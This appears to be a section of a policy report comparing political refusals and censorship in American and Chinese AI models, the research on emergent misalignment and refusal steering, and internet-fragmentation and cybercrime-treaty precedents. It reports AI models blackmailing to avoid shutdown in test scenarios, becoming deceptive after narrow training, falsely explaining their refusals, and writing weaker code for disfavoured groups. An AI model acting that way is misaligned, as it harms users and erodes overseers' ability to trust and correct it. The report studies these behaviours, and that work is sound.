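American models also treat governments unequally. The Oversight Board, the independent body that reviews Meta's decisions about online content, tested ten models in March 2026 for *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026). It asked them for protest flyers and satirical poems about leaders and governments in ten places. Five of these places actively punish criticism of the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey), and five do not (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK and the US). The models refused 34% of requests about the first group and 14% about the second.

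| Model | Refused, restrictive places | Refused, permissive places |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 59% | 16% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 35% | 7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 30% | 4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 30% | 1% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 30% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 24% | 23% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

The Chinese models do not stand out on this test. Three American models had a wider gap than either version of DeepSeek, and Google's two models behaved quite differently from each other. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote all five flyers requested against Donald Trump and none of the five against Xi Jinping. In one refusal it falsely said that it could not create such a flyer about "any other political leader". Anthropic reports that Claude scores 94% on the company's own test of political even-handedness (Osmonbekov, 2026, *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate*).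 A model can evidently score high overall and still treat particular requests very unevenly.

The Board sent its requests in English from Australia, where none of the restrictive laws apply. It could not determine why the models refused. Some cited foreign laws or the danger to protesters, but models' explanations of their own behaviour are unreliable. The models also refused requests about Taiwan unusually often, although Taiwan has strong protections for free speech, so local law cannot fully explain the refusals.

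The pattern was different when the Board asked for a yes-or-no opinion of a government or leader. The models refused 41% of the time for both groups of places. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Flash refused especially often, while Grok 4 Fast, Llama 4 Maverick and the DeepSeek models almost always answered. The models that did answer were more likely to recommend supporting the permissive governments, mainly because of Llama and Grok. Llama's reasoning described support for the US government as a civic duty. These preferences are political, though many people would agree with them.

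### State media in the training data

A government can influence models it does not regulate by filling the internet with its own material. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) searched the Chinese-language part of CulturaX, a public training dataset, for text that overlapped heavily with news the Chinese state had scripted or selected. They found more than 3.1 million such documents, which is 1.64% of the total and about 41 times the number from Chinese-language Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned certain political leaders and institutions, the share reached 24%.

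Researchers tested the effect of state-scripted Chinese news articles by using them to further train Llama 2, an American open-weight model originally trained on little Chinese text. After only 6,400 articles, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's in almost 80% of comparisons. Training on other Chinese news or ordinary Chinese web pages had weaker effects. The original model's answers described China as an autocracy, but after training on 64,000 state-scripted articles, the model's answers denied this.

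The researchers could not retrain commercial models, so they compared the models' answers in different languages. Nine research assistants read pairs of GPT-3.5 answers to the same question, one asked in Chinese and one in English, without knowing which was which. They judged the answer to the Chinese question more favourable to China's government 75.3% of the time. For questions unrelated to China, the figure was about 50%, as expected by chance. An AI judge found the same tendency in GPT-4o (84.0%) and Claude Opus (88.2%).

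These percentages measure how often the Chinese answer was more favourable, and a slight difference counts as much as a large one. They are not directly comparable with refusal rates, which measure something different.

The effect seems to extend beyond China. A comparison of 37 countries whose main language is spoken mostly within their borders found that, where the press was less free, commercial models tended to describe the government more favourably in the local language than in English. This is a correlation, and people may write favourably about their own country for reasons unrelated to state control. The Llama experiment makes state control a more credible explanation, but nobody outside the companies knows how closely the experiment resembles commercial training.

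### How much comes from law?

The largest differences concern China, and they separate most Chinese models from American and French ones, though GLM 5.2 is an exception. Chinese law is the most plausible main cause, although none of these studies proves it. Pan and Xu found that the gap in refusals narrowed sharply on 30 less sensitive questions, which would be odd if weaker technology or different customers were responsible. ChatGLM, the only Chinese model they tested from before the Interim Measures took effect in August 2023, also refused the least, but it is a single model and its academic origins might explain the result.

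Moonshot's filter is stronger evidence of a deliberate choice, because a model can't learn a separate filter from its training data. GLM 5.2's behavior suggests either that the law leaves companies some discretion or that Z.ai gives foreign users a less restricted model.

Pan and Xu found that switching the same model between Chinese and English changed its refusal rate far less than switching from an American model to a Chinese one. Language has more effect on tone than on refusals, and evidence from Waight and colleagues suggests that this effect comes from training data. State control of the media shapes some of that data, so the law can indirectly affect even American models.

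The American models' reluctance to criticise certain foreign leaders has no obvious legal source. None of the American rules described above calls for leniency towards Xi Jinping, and the Energy Department's neutrality clause seems to forbid it. Company policy and training data are more likely causes. American models also vary widely, even within one company, which suggests that developers could change this behaviour.

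The models differed least on non-political harmful requests, of which the Chinese models refused 100% and the American models 94.3%. This is encouraging for a shared safety standard, but the test is easy. The requests came from AdvBench, a collection published in 2023, so developers may have trained their models to refuse them. The collection also mixes requests about chemical and biological dangers with much milder ones about copyright.

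## Do political requirements change how safe a model is?

Chinese models refuse far more political requests than American ones, but they refuse harmful non-political requests about as often. That suggests a developer can add political rules without weakening a model's safeguards. The evidence is indirect, though, because nobody outside the companies knows how safe the same Chinese models would be without their political training. Some experiments provide more direct evidence by training a model to do one thing and checking what else changes.

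### How narrow training can spread

Betley and colleagues published the best-known experiment of this kind in 2025. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 ordinary programming requests, each answered with code that contained a security flaw. The examples never mentioned the flaws or any harmful purpose. When asked about subjects unrelated to programming, the model sometimes expressed a willingness to kill people or a wish to take over the world, while a model trained on secure code did not. The researchers named the effect "emergent misalignment".

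Betley and colleagues found that about 20% of GPT-4o's answers to eight test questions were misaligned, but they picked those questions after seeing the results, as Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*. On 48 questions fixed in advance, the rate was 6%.

The harmful examples don't have to involve code. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on wrong advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and found broad misalignment each time. A model trained on wrong car advice suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly larger effect than obviously wrong advice.

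According to the leading explanation, a model learns to imitate the many kinds of people described in its pre-training text, including villains. When it is then trained on insecure code, it can match the examples either by learning the specific habit of writing insecure code or by imitating a malicious character more, since such a character would write insecure code. Imitating the character also changes the model's answers about money or world government.

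Wang and colleagues tested this by comparing GPT-4o's internal activity before and after the harmful training. A pattern they called a "toxic persona" had become more active. Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and weakening it in the retrained models suppressed such answers. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found similar patterns in four open-weight models. The researchers searched a million web documents for the text most closely linked to these patterns and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

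Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, but only two of the 12 open-weight models they tested showed it in both training runs. These were the very large Chinese models DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B. The misalignment appeared late in training, after the model had mostly learned to write insecure code. In five of the seven affected runs, stopping training early avoided it while keeping at least 90% of the new skill.

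The training method also affects how misaligned a model becomes. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, trained the 32-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code. When they trained only a small set of added weights, 3.4% of its answers were misaligned, compared with 0.3% when they adjusted all the weights. They suggest that imitating a bad character is a shortcut, and that a model can learn the narrow task without it when all its weights can change. But training on openly harmful medical advice made over 20% of answers misaligned even when they adjusted all the weights.

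It is unclear how much of this applies to political training. A polite refusal to discuss Tiananmen Square does not resemble advice that harms the user, so emergent misalignment gives little reason to expect refusals to spread. A detailed but false account of the massacre is more like the subtly wrong advice. Still, Drake and Eberstadt note that in Wang and colleagues' experiments, about 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code had to be wrong before misalignment emerged. Political falsehoods presumably make up a much smaller share of a commercial model's post-training. Wang and colleagues also needed only about 200 harmless examples to reverse the misalignment caused by insecure code, and commercial post-training contains many more.

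### Training that stays narrow

Training meant to make models behave well often has the opposite problem, because its effects don't spread far enough. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied this at Anthropic in *Teaching Claude Why*, using fictional dilemmas such as whether to blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of these tests. Training it on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the assistant behaved well reduced the rate only to 15%. When the example answers also explained the ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%. Yet training so close to the test did not reduce misbehaviour in separate audits of other situations.

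The researchers got better results by training the model on conversations in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave thoughtful guidance. This matched the improvement on the original test with about a twenty-eighth as much training text, and it also improved the results of the wider audit. So how far the effects of training spread depends on what the examples teach as well as how many there are.

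Even changing a model's name could affect how safely it behaves. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario was not called Claude, presumably because it had learned its good behaviour as part of the Claude character. Anthropic trained the later Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios like those in the test, and it almost never blackmailed anyone in that test. But in situations unlike its training, it still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training.

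These findings are reassuring about political requirements, because the effects of a rule about Chinese history could stay as narrow as those of the blackmail training. They are less reassuring about safety requirements, because if safety training is equally narrow, two countries could adopt the same standard and test and each have a model that passes the test but behaves badly in situations it doesn't cover.

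### Political words and insecure code

The most direct evidence that political training can affect an unrelated task comes from *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), by the American cybersecurity company CrowdStrike. Its researchers tested DeepSeek-R1 on 50 programming tasks and told the model whom it was working for, varying this in 121 ways. The customer was irrelevant to the task, so mentioning it should not have changed the code. The researchers ran the model from its downloaded weights, without DeepSeek's filters.

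R1 wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time when the prompt mentioned no customer, and 27.2% of the time when it said the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. CrowdStrike describes this as an increase of almost 50%, but it is 43%, or 8.2 percentage points. Mentions of Uyghurs and Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, also made the code significantly less secure.

R1 refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, while Western models almost always agreed. In some of these cases, R1 wrote a full plan for the task in its visible reasoning and then refused in one line.

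The finding is plausible, but it appears to rest on one company's tests and needs independent replication. CrowdStrike sells security products, so it has a commercial interest in new threats. An AI judge scored the code and was 91% accurate on a sample of 85 answers that a human had also scored. The company gives an exact rate of vulnerable code for only one of the politically sensitive combinations. Each combination produced 250 answers. In a rough calculation that treats these as independent, a gap of 8.2 points would arise by chance about 3% of the time, so a few gaps that large are likely among 121 combinations even if the wording has no effect. It would be more surprising for the significant results to fall on Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong by chance.

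The cause is uncertain as well. CrowdStrike doubts that DeepSeek deliberately trained R1 to write insecure code. It suggests that political training may have taught the model to associate certain groups with negative behaviour, a form of emergent misalignment. A simpler cause is also possible. Lin describes how R1 can stop reasoning step by step when a prompt mixes ordinary and politically sensitive questions. CrowdStrike found that reasoning models generally write safer code than other models of the same size, so R1 might write less secure code when it stops reasoning, even if it has learned no negative association with the customer.

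CrowdStrike also tested a smaller model that DeepSeek had made by training Meta's Llama on R1's answers. It showed much the same biases, often more strongly. If that result holds up, a model can acquire these biases by training on another model's answers, even if it was originally developed in a different country.

### Spillover within politics

There is better evidence that political training spreads to other political subjects. *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026), by CEIAS, a Slovak research institute that studies Asia, tested four Chinese models on the same 40 questions about each of 37 places. Kimi K2.5 replaced the requested information with Chinese government positions in about a third of its answers on sensitive topics, and DeepSeek V3.2 did so in about a quarter. When asked how Australia views the international order, for example, Kimi soon began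 discussing the leadership of the Chinese Communist Party.

This behaviour depended more on the topic than on the country. Questions about human rights or political opposition often produced it, whether the country was friendly or hostile to China, while questions about food or geography almost never did. Taiwan was an exception, and Qwen's answer about its cuisine began with the statement that Taiwan is an inalienable part of China. On the ten most affected topics, official Chinese content displaced much or all of the answer 59% of the time in Chinese, compared with 24% in English.

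CEIAS reached the models through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to various hosts, so some answers may reflect instructions that a host added. It asked each question only once in each language and used Claude to score the answers. Even so, the results are consistent with political training affecting related subjects but little beyond them. That makes a model unreliable for foreign-policy analysis but no more likely to help with a weapon.

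### Models without their political refusals

If political refusals and safety refusals depend on the same part of a model, removing one should weaken the other. *Refusal Steering* (García-Ferrero, Montero and Orus, 2025) provides the clearest test. The researchers work for Multiverse Computing, a company that modifies AI models, and they altered three Chinese Qwen models to reduce political refusals. They measured political refusals with 340 sensitive questions about China, counting evasive and propagandistic answers as refusals, and measured safety with 100 harmful requests, such as those involving fraud and disinformation.

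| Model | Political refusals, before and after | Refusals of harmful requests, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 80 billion parameters | 92% → 24% | 99% → 99% |
| Qwen, 4 billion, reasoning | 81% → 35% | 98% → 78% |
| Qwen, 4 billion, standard | 89% → 33% | 99% → 55% |

The largest model lost most of its political refusals and kept its safety refusals, while both small models lost some of each. García-Ferrero and colleagues believe that a large model represents different kinds of refusal separately and a small one merges them. If so, it should be easier to remove political refusals without affecting safety refusals in frontier models, which are larger still. But with only three models, the difference could have another cause.

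The result for the large model also comes from the best of eight versions. The other seven refused only 81–92% of the harmful requests, so separation was possible but took some care. The best version's score on a test of engineering knowledge also fell from 77% to 68%. One failure in 100 requests is consistent with a true failure rate of about 5%, which would be far too high for requests for help with a biological weapon.

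The researchers also tried adding refusals, which is closer to what a government would require. Raising the large model's refusal rate on questions about world politics from 25% to nearly 50% had little effect on ordinary requests, and the effect was still modest at 72%. But when they tried to make the model refuse every political question, it refused most ordinary requests too. A narrow political requirement may therefore disrupt a model's other behavior less than a broad one.

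*R1 1776* is better known but much less informative. Perplexity, an American search company, made it by retraining DeepSeek-R1 to discuss subjects censored in China. Perplexity tested the model on more than 1,000 sensitive questions and reported that its mathematics and reasoning were as good as the original's. The company reported no tests of whether the model still refused dangerous requests, and there seems to be no independent safety comparison.

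Any safety comparison between R1 and R1 1776, the politically retrained version, would have to start from R1's raw weights. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that in DeepSeek's own safety tests, about 10% of R1's answers were unsafe with the company's filter and over 20% without it. Someone who compared R1 1776 with the filtered R1 service could easily blame the retraining for a weakness that was already in R1's weights.

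A technical change can also undo the retraining. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (2025) compared two copies of a smaller R1 1776 model, one of which stored its weights less precisely to save memory. The compressed copy refused to discuss ten groups of political topics that the other discussed. Perplexity had been serving the compressed copy to customers and fixed the problem by 8 April 2025. An inspector who tests one copy of a model therefore can't assume the copy in use behaves the same way.

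### Can a model lie about politics and be honest about itself?

Political training might also reduce safety in a way that refusal tests don't detect. People who supervise AI systems often rely on what the systems report, such as whether they ran a test or changed a file. Suppose a developer trains a model to state an official falsehood about history, although the model has learned the truth from other text. The model may learn only to repeat that falsehood, or it may learn more generally to say what an authority wants to hear. In the second case, its reports about its own conduct would become less trustworthy, and a safety standard that relied on them would be weaker.

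In two experiments, models trained to give harmful answers on one subject became less honest about others. Schreiber and Goldstein found that training GPT-4o on insecure code increased deception by 23.1 percentage points, the largest effect they measured, and raised its tendency to repeat common falsehoods by 19.5 points. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice lowered its score on an honesty test from 56.3% to 46.2%.

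Kutasov and colleagues suggest another way this could happen. When they taught a model new facts through example conversations, it made more things up than when they taught it the same facts through documents. They suspect the conversations also taught it that the assistant makes things up when asked about the subject. Their facts were about Claude's own principles, but conversations containing official falsehoods could have the same effect.

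The main reply is that a model can refuse to discuss a subject without lying about it. A model that says it won't discuss Tiananmen Square hasn't said anything false, and a developer could train it to be open about its refusals. In *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?*, Yadav, Ortu and colleagues (2025) similarly distinguish "hard censorship", meaning explicit refusals, from "soft censorship", which includes rewriting history and leaving out facts. A country that required only refusals would avoid most of the honesty problem.

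China's testing standard requires models to refuse some questions, but it also fails models that refuse too often. García-Ferrero and colleagues found that the original Qwen model often recited government positions instead of declining to answer. After they removed this behaviour, the model gave detailed answers with several points of view, so it already had the necessary knowledge.

*Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara, 2025) compared DeepSeek-R1's visible reasoning with its final answers on 99 heavily censored topics. In nearly every case, the reasoning contained more words relevant to the topic. This may be partly because the reasoning is often longer than the answer. But the comparison also shows that R1's political training had not removed these subjects from its reasoning, where a supervisor could still see them. If a developer also trained the reasoning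 to follow the official account, supervisors would lose this way of checking what the answers omit.

None of these studies tested whether a model trained on political falsehoods becomes less truthful about its own actions, so the argument is still a hypothesis, though a reasonable one. It applies much more to false answers than to refusals, and it applies to any government or company that requires false answers.

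### How far separation is shown

In at least one large model, researchers removed most political refusals without measurably reducing general safety refusals. This is good evidence that the two kinds of refusal can be separated, but it comes from one company and a fairly easy test. Weaker evidence suggests that political training has worsened the code R1 writes. Nobody has shown that political training makes a model harder to stop or more willing to help with weapons or cyberattacks, but researchers have barely looked.

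Comparing existing models can't show whether political requirements affect safety, because the models differ in too many other ways. For example, DeepSeek's R1 seems to be both more censored and less safe than its V3. *R1dacted* (2025) reports that V3 censored only 13.4% of 10,030 questions chosen because R1 tends to censor them. In DeepSeek's tests, V3 without its filter gave unsafe answers about 15% of the time, against more than 20% for R1. But R1 also had extra training in reasoning, which could by itself explain the difference in safety.

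The missing experiment would take several copies of one model and vary only their political training. The design below is this report's own suggestion.

| Copy | Additional training |
|---|---|
| A | None |
| B | Refuse a set of political questions |
| C | Answer the same political questions with an official falsehood |
| D | Refuse an equal number of harmless non-political questions |
| E | Answer the same non-political questions with a falsehood |

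If B were less safe than A, training a model to refuse political questions would have reduced its safety. If C were less safe than B, the falsehoods would have reduced it further. Copies D and E would show whether the political content matters or whether any training in refusal or falsehood has the same effect. Researchers should test how each copy responds to dangerous biology and cyberattack requests, whether it writes secure code, whether it obeys shutdown orders and whether it reports truthfully on its own work.

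Researchers testing whether political requirements change a model's safety would need large models, since Schreiber and Goldstein found consistent emergent misalignment only above 200 billion parameters. They would also need several training runs and many more than 100 test requests. Showing with 95% confidence that a model fails less than once in 1,000 requests takes about 3,000 requests without a failure. A developer with a frontier model could run this experiment fairly cheaply, and could use American or European requirements as easily as Chinese ones.

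### Who controls a controllable model?

Even if political requirements could be perfectly separated from safety, countries would still have to decide who should control a model. A model is controllable if some authorised person can direct, correct and stop it, whoever that person is. China might give the final word to a regulator, while the United States might leave it to the company or customer that runs the model. Both would still want the model to stop when the authorised person orders it to, and neither would gain from a model that obeys nobody.

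A shared standard could therefore require every system to obey shutdown orders from its authorised controller, while letting each country decide who that controller is. It would pass the overlap test because every country permits a system to stop when its controller orders it to.

This works less well when one system operates in two countries and receives opposite orders. A rule that any authorised order to stop prevails would prevent deadlock, but it would also let one government switch off a service that another depends on. Countries would probably accept this rule only for systems on their own territory.

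Better methods of controlling models would also help a censor as much as a safety team. García-Ferrero and colleagues used the same technique to remove a model's political refusals and to add new ones. A government could therefore want every frontier model to be controllable and still object to sharing the best methods with a rival. Controllability also doesn't protect anyone from a reckless operator, because a model that reliably obeys will help its operator attack a power grid unless other safeguards prevent it.

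## What stayed common when the internet split along national lines?

Researchers have separated political refusals from safety refusals in only one large model so far. The internet has a much longer record of a similar separation. Governments have imposed conflicting content rules on it since the 1990s, while the networks in their countries have kept exchanging data.

### What fragmentation means

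People who say that the internet is fragmenting can mean several things. Drake, Cerf and Kleinwächter (2016), in *Internet Fragmentation*, a paper for the World Economic Forum, distinguish three types:

- Technical fragmentation: conditions in the infrastructure that stop systems from fully exchanging data or working consistently everywhere.
- Governmental fragmentation: policies that restrict how people use the internet to create, distribute or access information, such as website blocking.
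- Commercial fragmentation: business practices with the same effect, such as closed platforms and geoblocking.

Technical fragmentation mostly breaks up the internet itself, while the other types mostly restrict what people do on it. Engineers describe the internet as four layers, running from physical links through addressing and transport up to applications such as email. Drake and colleagues add a fifth, for content and transactions. Governments usually aim to control this fifth layer, and they sometimes interfere with the lower ones to do so.

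The internet scholar Milton Mueller argues in *Internet Fragmentation Exists, But Not In the Way That You Think* that most of what is called fragmentation is "alignment", an attempt to make a global network fit national borders. The internet has always consisted of separate networks whose operators choose whom to connect to and what to block. These networks form one internet because they share protocols, the common rules for formatting, addressing and routing data. A network is more useful the more people it reaches, so a country that abandoned the protocols would lose far more than it gained. Mueller adds that democracies, including Germany and the United States, also press for alignment.

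The objection is useful because it separates compatibility from access. A phone in Beijing that can't open a blocked website is still fully compatible with the site's server. But Mueller's reassurance is limited, because a government can cut off nearly all foreign websites without changing any protocol.

### Filtering on a shared network

China's filtering system, often called the Great Firewall, works mainly where Chinese networks connect to foreign ones. It blocks the addresses of some servers, returns false answers when a device looks up a banned site's name, and breaks off connections that show signs of prohibited content. These methods depend on the internet's shared protocols, because a filter can only recognise traffic in a format it was built to read. Chinese networks still get their addresses from the same regional registry as Japanese and Australian ones. The global root, the master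 list of top-level domains, includes China's .cn.

One country's content rules have occasionally affected users elsewhere through the internet's shared layers. In February 2008, Pakistan ordered its internet providers to block YouTube. Pakistan Telecom did this by announcing a false route to YouTube's addresses. A carrier in Hong Kong passed the announcement on, and much of the world lost access to YouTube for about two hours. In March 2010, some users in Chile received China's false answers for sites such as Facebook because their lookups had reached a root server in Beijing. These incidents resemble spillover in a model, except that foreign users noticed the faults and engineers could trace them.

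Russia's "sovereign internet" law took effect in November 2019. Operators must install equipment that lets the regulator, Roskomnadzor, inspect, slow or block traffic, and the regulator can take central control of routing when it sees a threat. The law also created a national copy of the domain name system, so that Russian sites could still work if the country lost access to the global one.

The shared layers survived even Russia's invasion of Ukraine. In early 2022, Ukraine asked ICANN, the American non-profit that coordinates the root, to revoke Russia's .ru domain. It also asked the European address registry to withdraw Russian addresses. Both refused, saying they had to stay neutral. The American carriers Cogent and Lumen stopped serving Russian customers, but Russian networks could still reach the rest of the world by other routes.

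Governments now strain the shared internet mostly by cutting connections while still using the common protocols. Iran cut off almost all foreign traffic for about a week during protests in November 2019. Since 2025, Russian authorities have repeatedly shut down mobile internet in many regions, later letting through only an approved list of mainly Russian services. Russia's copy of the domain name system would also make a lasting split easier if the government wanted one.

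### The Dubai conference

Networks adopted the shared protocols without a treaty, and governments failed to agree on one when they negotiated over related issues. In December 2012, the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, held a conference in Dubai to revise a 1988 treaty on how telephone networks connect and pay each other. Russia, China and several Arab states circulated a proposal to give governments equal rights to manage internet names and addresses and authority over their "national internet segment", but withdrew it after strong opposition.

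The final text dealt mostly with telecommunications, and its first article excluded the content of messages. But it also included a request for states to act against spam, and an attached non-binding resolution encouraged a larger role for the ITU in internet policy. The United States argued that nobody can regulate spam without judging content, so states could use the spam clause to justify censorship. After delegates voted 77 to 33 to add a line about states' right of access to international services, the United States and Britain announced that they would not sign.

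Eighty-nine of the 144 states entitled to sign did so in Dubai, including Russia, China and many African and Arab countries. The other 55 included the United States, Japan, India and most of Europe. Traffic between the two groups continued as before, because networks connect under private contracts and use standards written by engineers.

Explicitly excluding content therefore failed to reassure countries that saw a way around the exclusion elsewhere in the text. An AI safety treaty with a clause on "harmful information" would probably meet the same objection, even if its drafters meant only information about weapons.

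### From Budapest to Hanoi

Fighting cybercrime is a closer parallel to AI safety because it requires governments to help each other. The Council of Europe's Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, opened for signature in 2001, requires members to outlaw offences such as breaking into computers, give their police powers to preserve and seize electronic evidence, and assist one another's investigations. The negotiators could not agree to outlaw racist material, partly because the United States objected on free-speech grounds. They put that ban in a separate protocol, which the United States has not joined.

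The main cybercrime convention had 82 parties on 2 June 2026 (Council of Europe, *State of signatures, ratifications and accessions to the Convention on Cybercrime*, 2026), but China, India and Russia are not among them. Propp and Kennedy-Mayo report in *From Budapest to Hanoi* (2025) that many in the Global South see it as a European treaty that does not represent them. Russia helped prepare the convention but then objected to an article on cross-border access to data. Alexander Seger, who formerly ran the secretariat of the convention's committee, argued in Just Security that Russia's real objection was that most members rejected its vision of state control over information. Seger is not neutral, but Russia's own drafts support his reading.

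Russia persuaded the UN General Assembly in 2019 to begin work on a new treaty. It wanted the treaty to cover extremism and incitement to "subversive" activities, among many other offences. China proposed banning the spread of false information, as The Record's *China proposes UN treaty criminalizes ‘dissemination of false information’* reported during the talks. A coalition of mostly democratic countries held out for a narrow treaty on crimes such as hacking.

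The coalition largely won. The UN Convention against Cybercrime takes its main offences and investigative powers from the Budapest Convention and omits extremism, subversion and false information. Article 4 requires members to punish online versions of crimes covered by other UN treaties they have joined, but it creates no new crimes. In return, Russia and its allies got a promise of negotiations on a supplementary protocol, which could add more offences. The countries could not agree on the word "cybercrime", so they gave the treaty a compromise title of 33 words.

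The treaty does regulate some content, namely child sexual abuse material and intimate images shared without consent. Before the negotiating committee approved the text in August 2024, Iran called for votes on deleting seven provisions, one of them jointly with the Democratic Republic of the Congo. All the proposals failed. The United Nations' *Report of the Ad Hoc Committee to Elaborate a Comprehensive International Convention* (2024) gives the vote counts for five of them.

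| Provision to delete | For deletion | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on using the treaty to suppress human rights | 23 | 102 | 26 |
| Safeguards on investigative powers | 11 | 110 | 30 |
| Right to refuse help with discriminatory prosecutions | 25 | 109 | 17 |
| The words "without right" in the offence on child abuse material | 44 | 98 | 11 |
| Option to narrow the definition of child abuse material | 51 | 94 | 10 |

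The closest votes on the UN cybercrime convention were about child abuse material. All the countries wanted to ban it, but they disagreed about exceptions. CADE's *UN approves its first comprehensive convention on cybercrime* reports that Iran, Saudi Arabia, Rwanda and others feared the phrase "without right" would create loopholes, while Japan defended it as a protection for free expression. Countries that all want AI models to refuse help with pathogens could similarly disagree about exceptions for researchers.

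The committee then approved the whole text without a vote, which was possible partly because the treaty sets minimum requirements. Iran said in its *I.R.Iran Explanation of Position* (2024) that the article on intimate images did not limit its own, stricter laws on obscene material. Minimum requirements would suit AI safeguards too, since a country could still make models refuse more. The treaty also lets members opt out of some provisions. According to the Dutch Treaty Database's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime*, Qatar ratified the treaty but rejected the articles on child abuse material, grooming and intimate images as contrary to Islamic law and its own social values. If countries could opt out of an AI safety treaty's central safeguards, their ratifications would mean little.

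Human rights groups still oppose the treaty. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, objects that most of the investigative powers are mandatory while each state decides how to apply the safeguards. Members must also share electronic evidence of any "serious crime", meaning one with a maximum sentence of at least four years, and some countries punish criticism of the government that severely. Propp and Kennedy-Mayo reply that the safeguards go further than those in earlier UN crime treaties. A government may refuse to help if it suspects that the purpose is to punish someone for their political opinions. That protects people whose data is in a country willing to refuse, but not people whose own government already holds the evidence.

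Seventy-two countries and organisations signed the UN Cybercrime Convention in Hanoi in October 2025, and the number had risen to 96 by 4 December 2026 (Propp, 2026, *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse*). Germany, Canada and India signed during 2026. But the treaty needs 40 ratifications to take effect, and only Qatar, Azerbaijan and Vietnam had ratified it. The United States, whose companies hold much of the evidence that foreign police want, had not signed. Russia planned to ratify with reservations, according to Meduza's August 2026 report, *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against ‘extremism,’ ‘subversion,’*.

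Postponing the dispute over content made agreement on the treaty possible, but the dispute has since returned and now includes AI. Negotiators are due to discuss a supplementary protocol from 18 to 29 January 2027. Anjum and Abdalla (2026), in *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?*, describe a Chinese proposal to criminalise the intentional spreading of false information with AI and a Russian one that covers extremism and public disorder. The European Union, Britain and Norway want proof that existing law leaves a gap before they accept new offences. The United States calls the talks premature, according to Digital Watch's *UN Cybercrime Convention Protocol talks reveal competing visions*. A protocol is a distant prospect in any case, because the treaty must have at least 60 members before they can consider adopting one.

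### How far one country's content rules reach

Since no treaty settled the conflicts over content, national courts had to decide how far each country's rules applied.

In the best-known early case, the anti-racism group LICRA sued Yahoo in Paris in 2000 because people in France could view Nazi memorabilia on its American auction site, in breach of French law. Yahoo said it couldn't reliably tell where its visitors were. The court consulted three experts, including Vinton Cerf, who later co-wrote the paper on fragmentation. They estimated that Yahoo could identify about 70% of French users from their internet addresses, and about 90% if it also asked users where they were. In November 2000 the court ordered Yahoo to block French users or pay 100,000 francs a day.

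Yahoo soon banned most such items from its auctions worldwide but denied that the order was the reason. An American court held in 2001 that enforcing the order in the United States would violate the constitutional protection of free speech. An appeals court dismissed that case in 2006 without settling the question. Whatever Yahoo's motive, users everywhere ended up with a stricter rule than their own law required. Ball and Hackemann fear the same could happen with AI.

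In 2019, the EU's highest court limited the territorial reach of the "right to be forgotten". France's data protection authority, CNIL, had fined Google €100,000 for refusing to apply the right to search results worldwide. The court decided that EU law requires Google to remove the results only within the EU, but that Google must also prevent or seriously discourage people there from finding them through foreign versions of the site. It noted that many other countries do not recognise this right or balance it differently against access to information. But it did not forbid national authorities from ordering worldwide removal in particular cases.

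Two years earlier, in 2017, Canada's Supreme Court had upheld by seven to two an order for Google to remove a distributor's websites from its search results worldwide. Equustek, a small technology company, had accused the distributor of relabelling its products and using its trade secrets to make a competing one. A lower court issued the order against Google after the distributor ignored earlier court orders and left the province. The Supreme Court reasoned that most countries would consider such sales wrong, and that Google could ask for a change if the order made it break another country's law.

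The decisions suggest a reasonable division for AI, with local rules where values differ and wider ones where countries condemn the same conduct. But later in 2017, an American court blocked enforcement of the Equustek order in the United States because it conflicted with a law that protects internet companies from liability for other people's content. Canada and the United States both opposed the theft of trade secrets but disagreed over what Google had to do about it. Countries that agree a risk is catastrophic could likewise disagree over who must prevent it.

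Some AI companies already block whole countries, but location-based rules of this kind cannot reach published weights.

### Why a safeguard is different from a protocol

Engineers designed the internet in layers, so networks can deliver data without interpreting its content. This makes it easier to separate content from the shared system. An AI model isn't divided this way, so researchers have to test whether politics and safety can be separated.

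The incentives differ too. In an example with invented numbers, each of ten countries loses 3 units by adopting either a protocol or a safeguard. With the protocol, a country gains 1 unit for every other country it can connect to. With the safeguard, each adopter lowers the risk to every country, including itself, by 1 unit.

| | Each country's result if all ten adopt | Result for one that drops out while nine stay |
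|---|---|---|
| Protocol | 9 − 3 = 6 | 0 |
| Safeguard | 10 − 3 = 7 | 9 |

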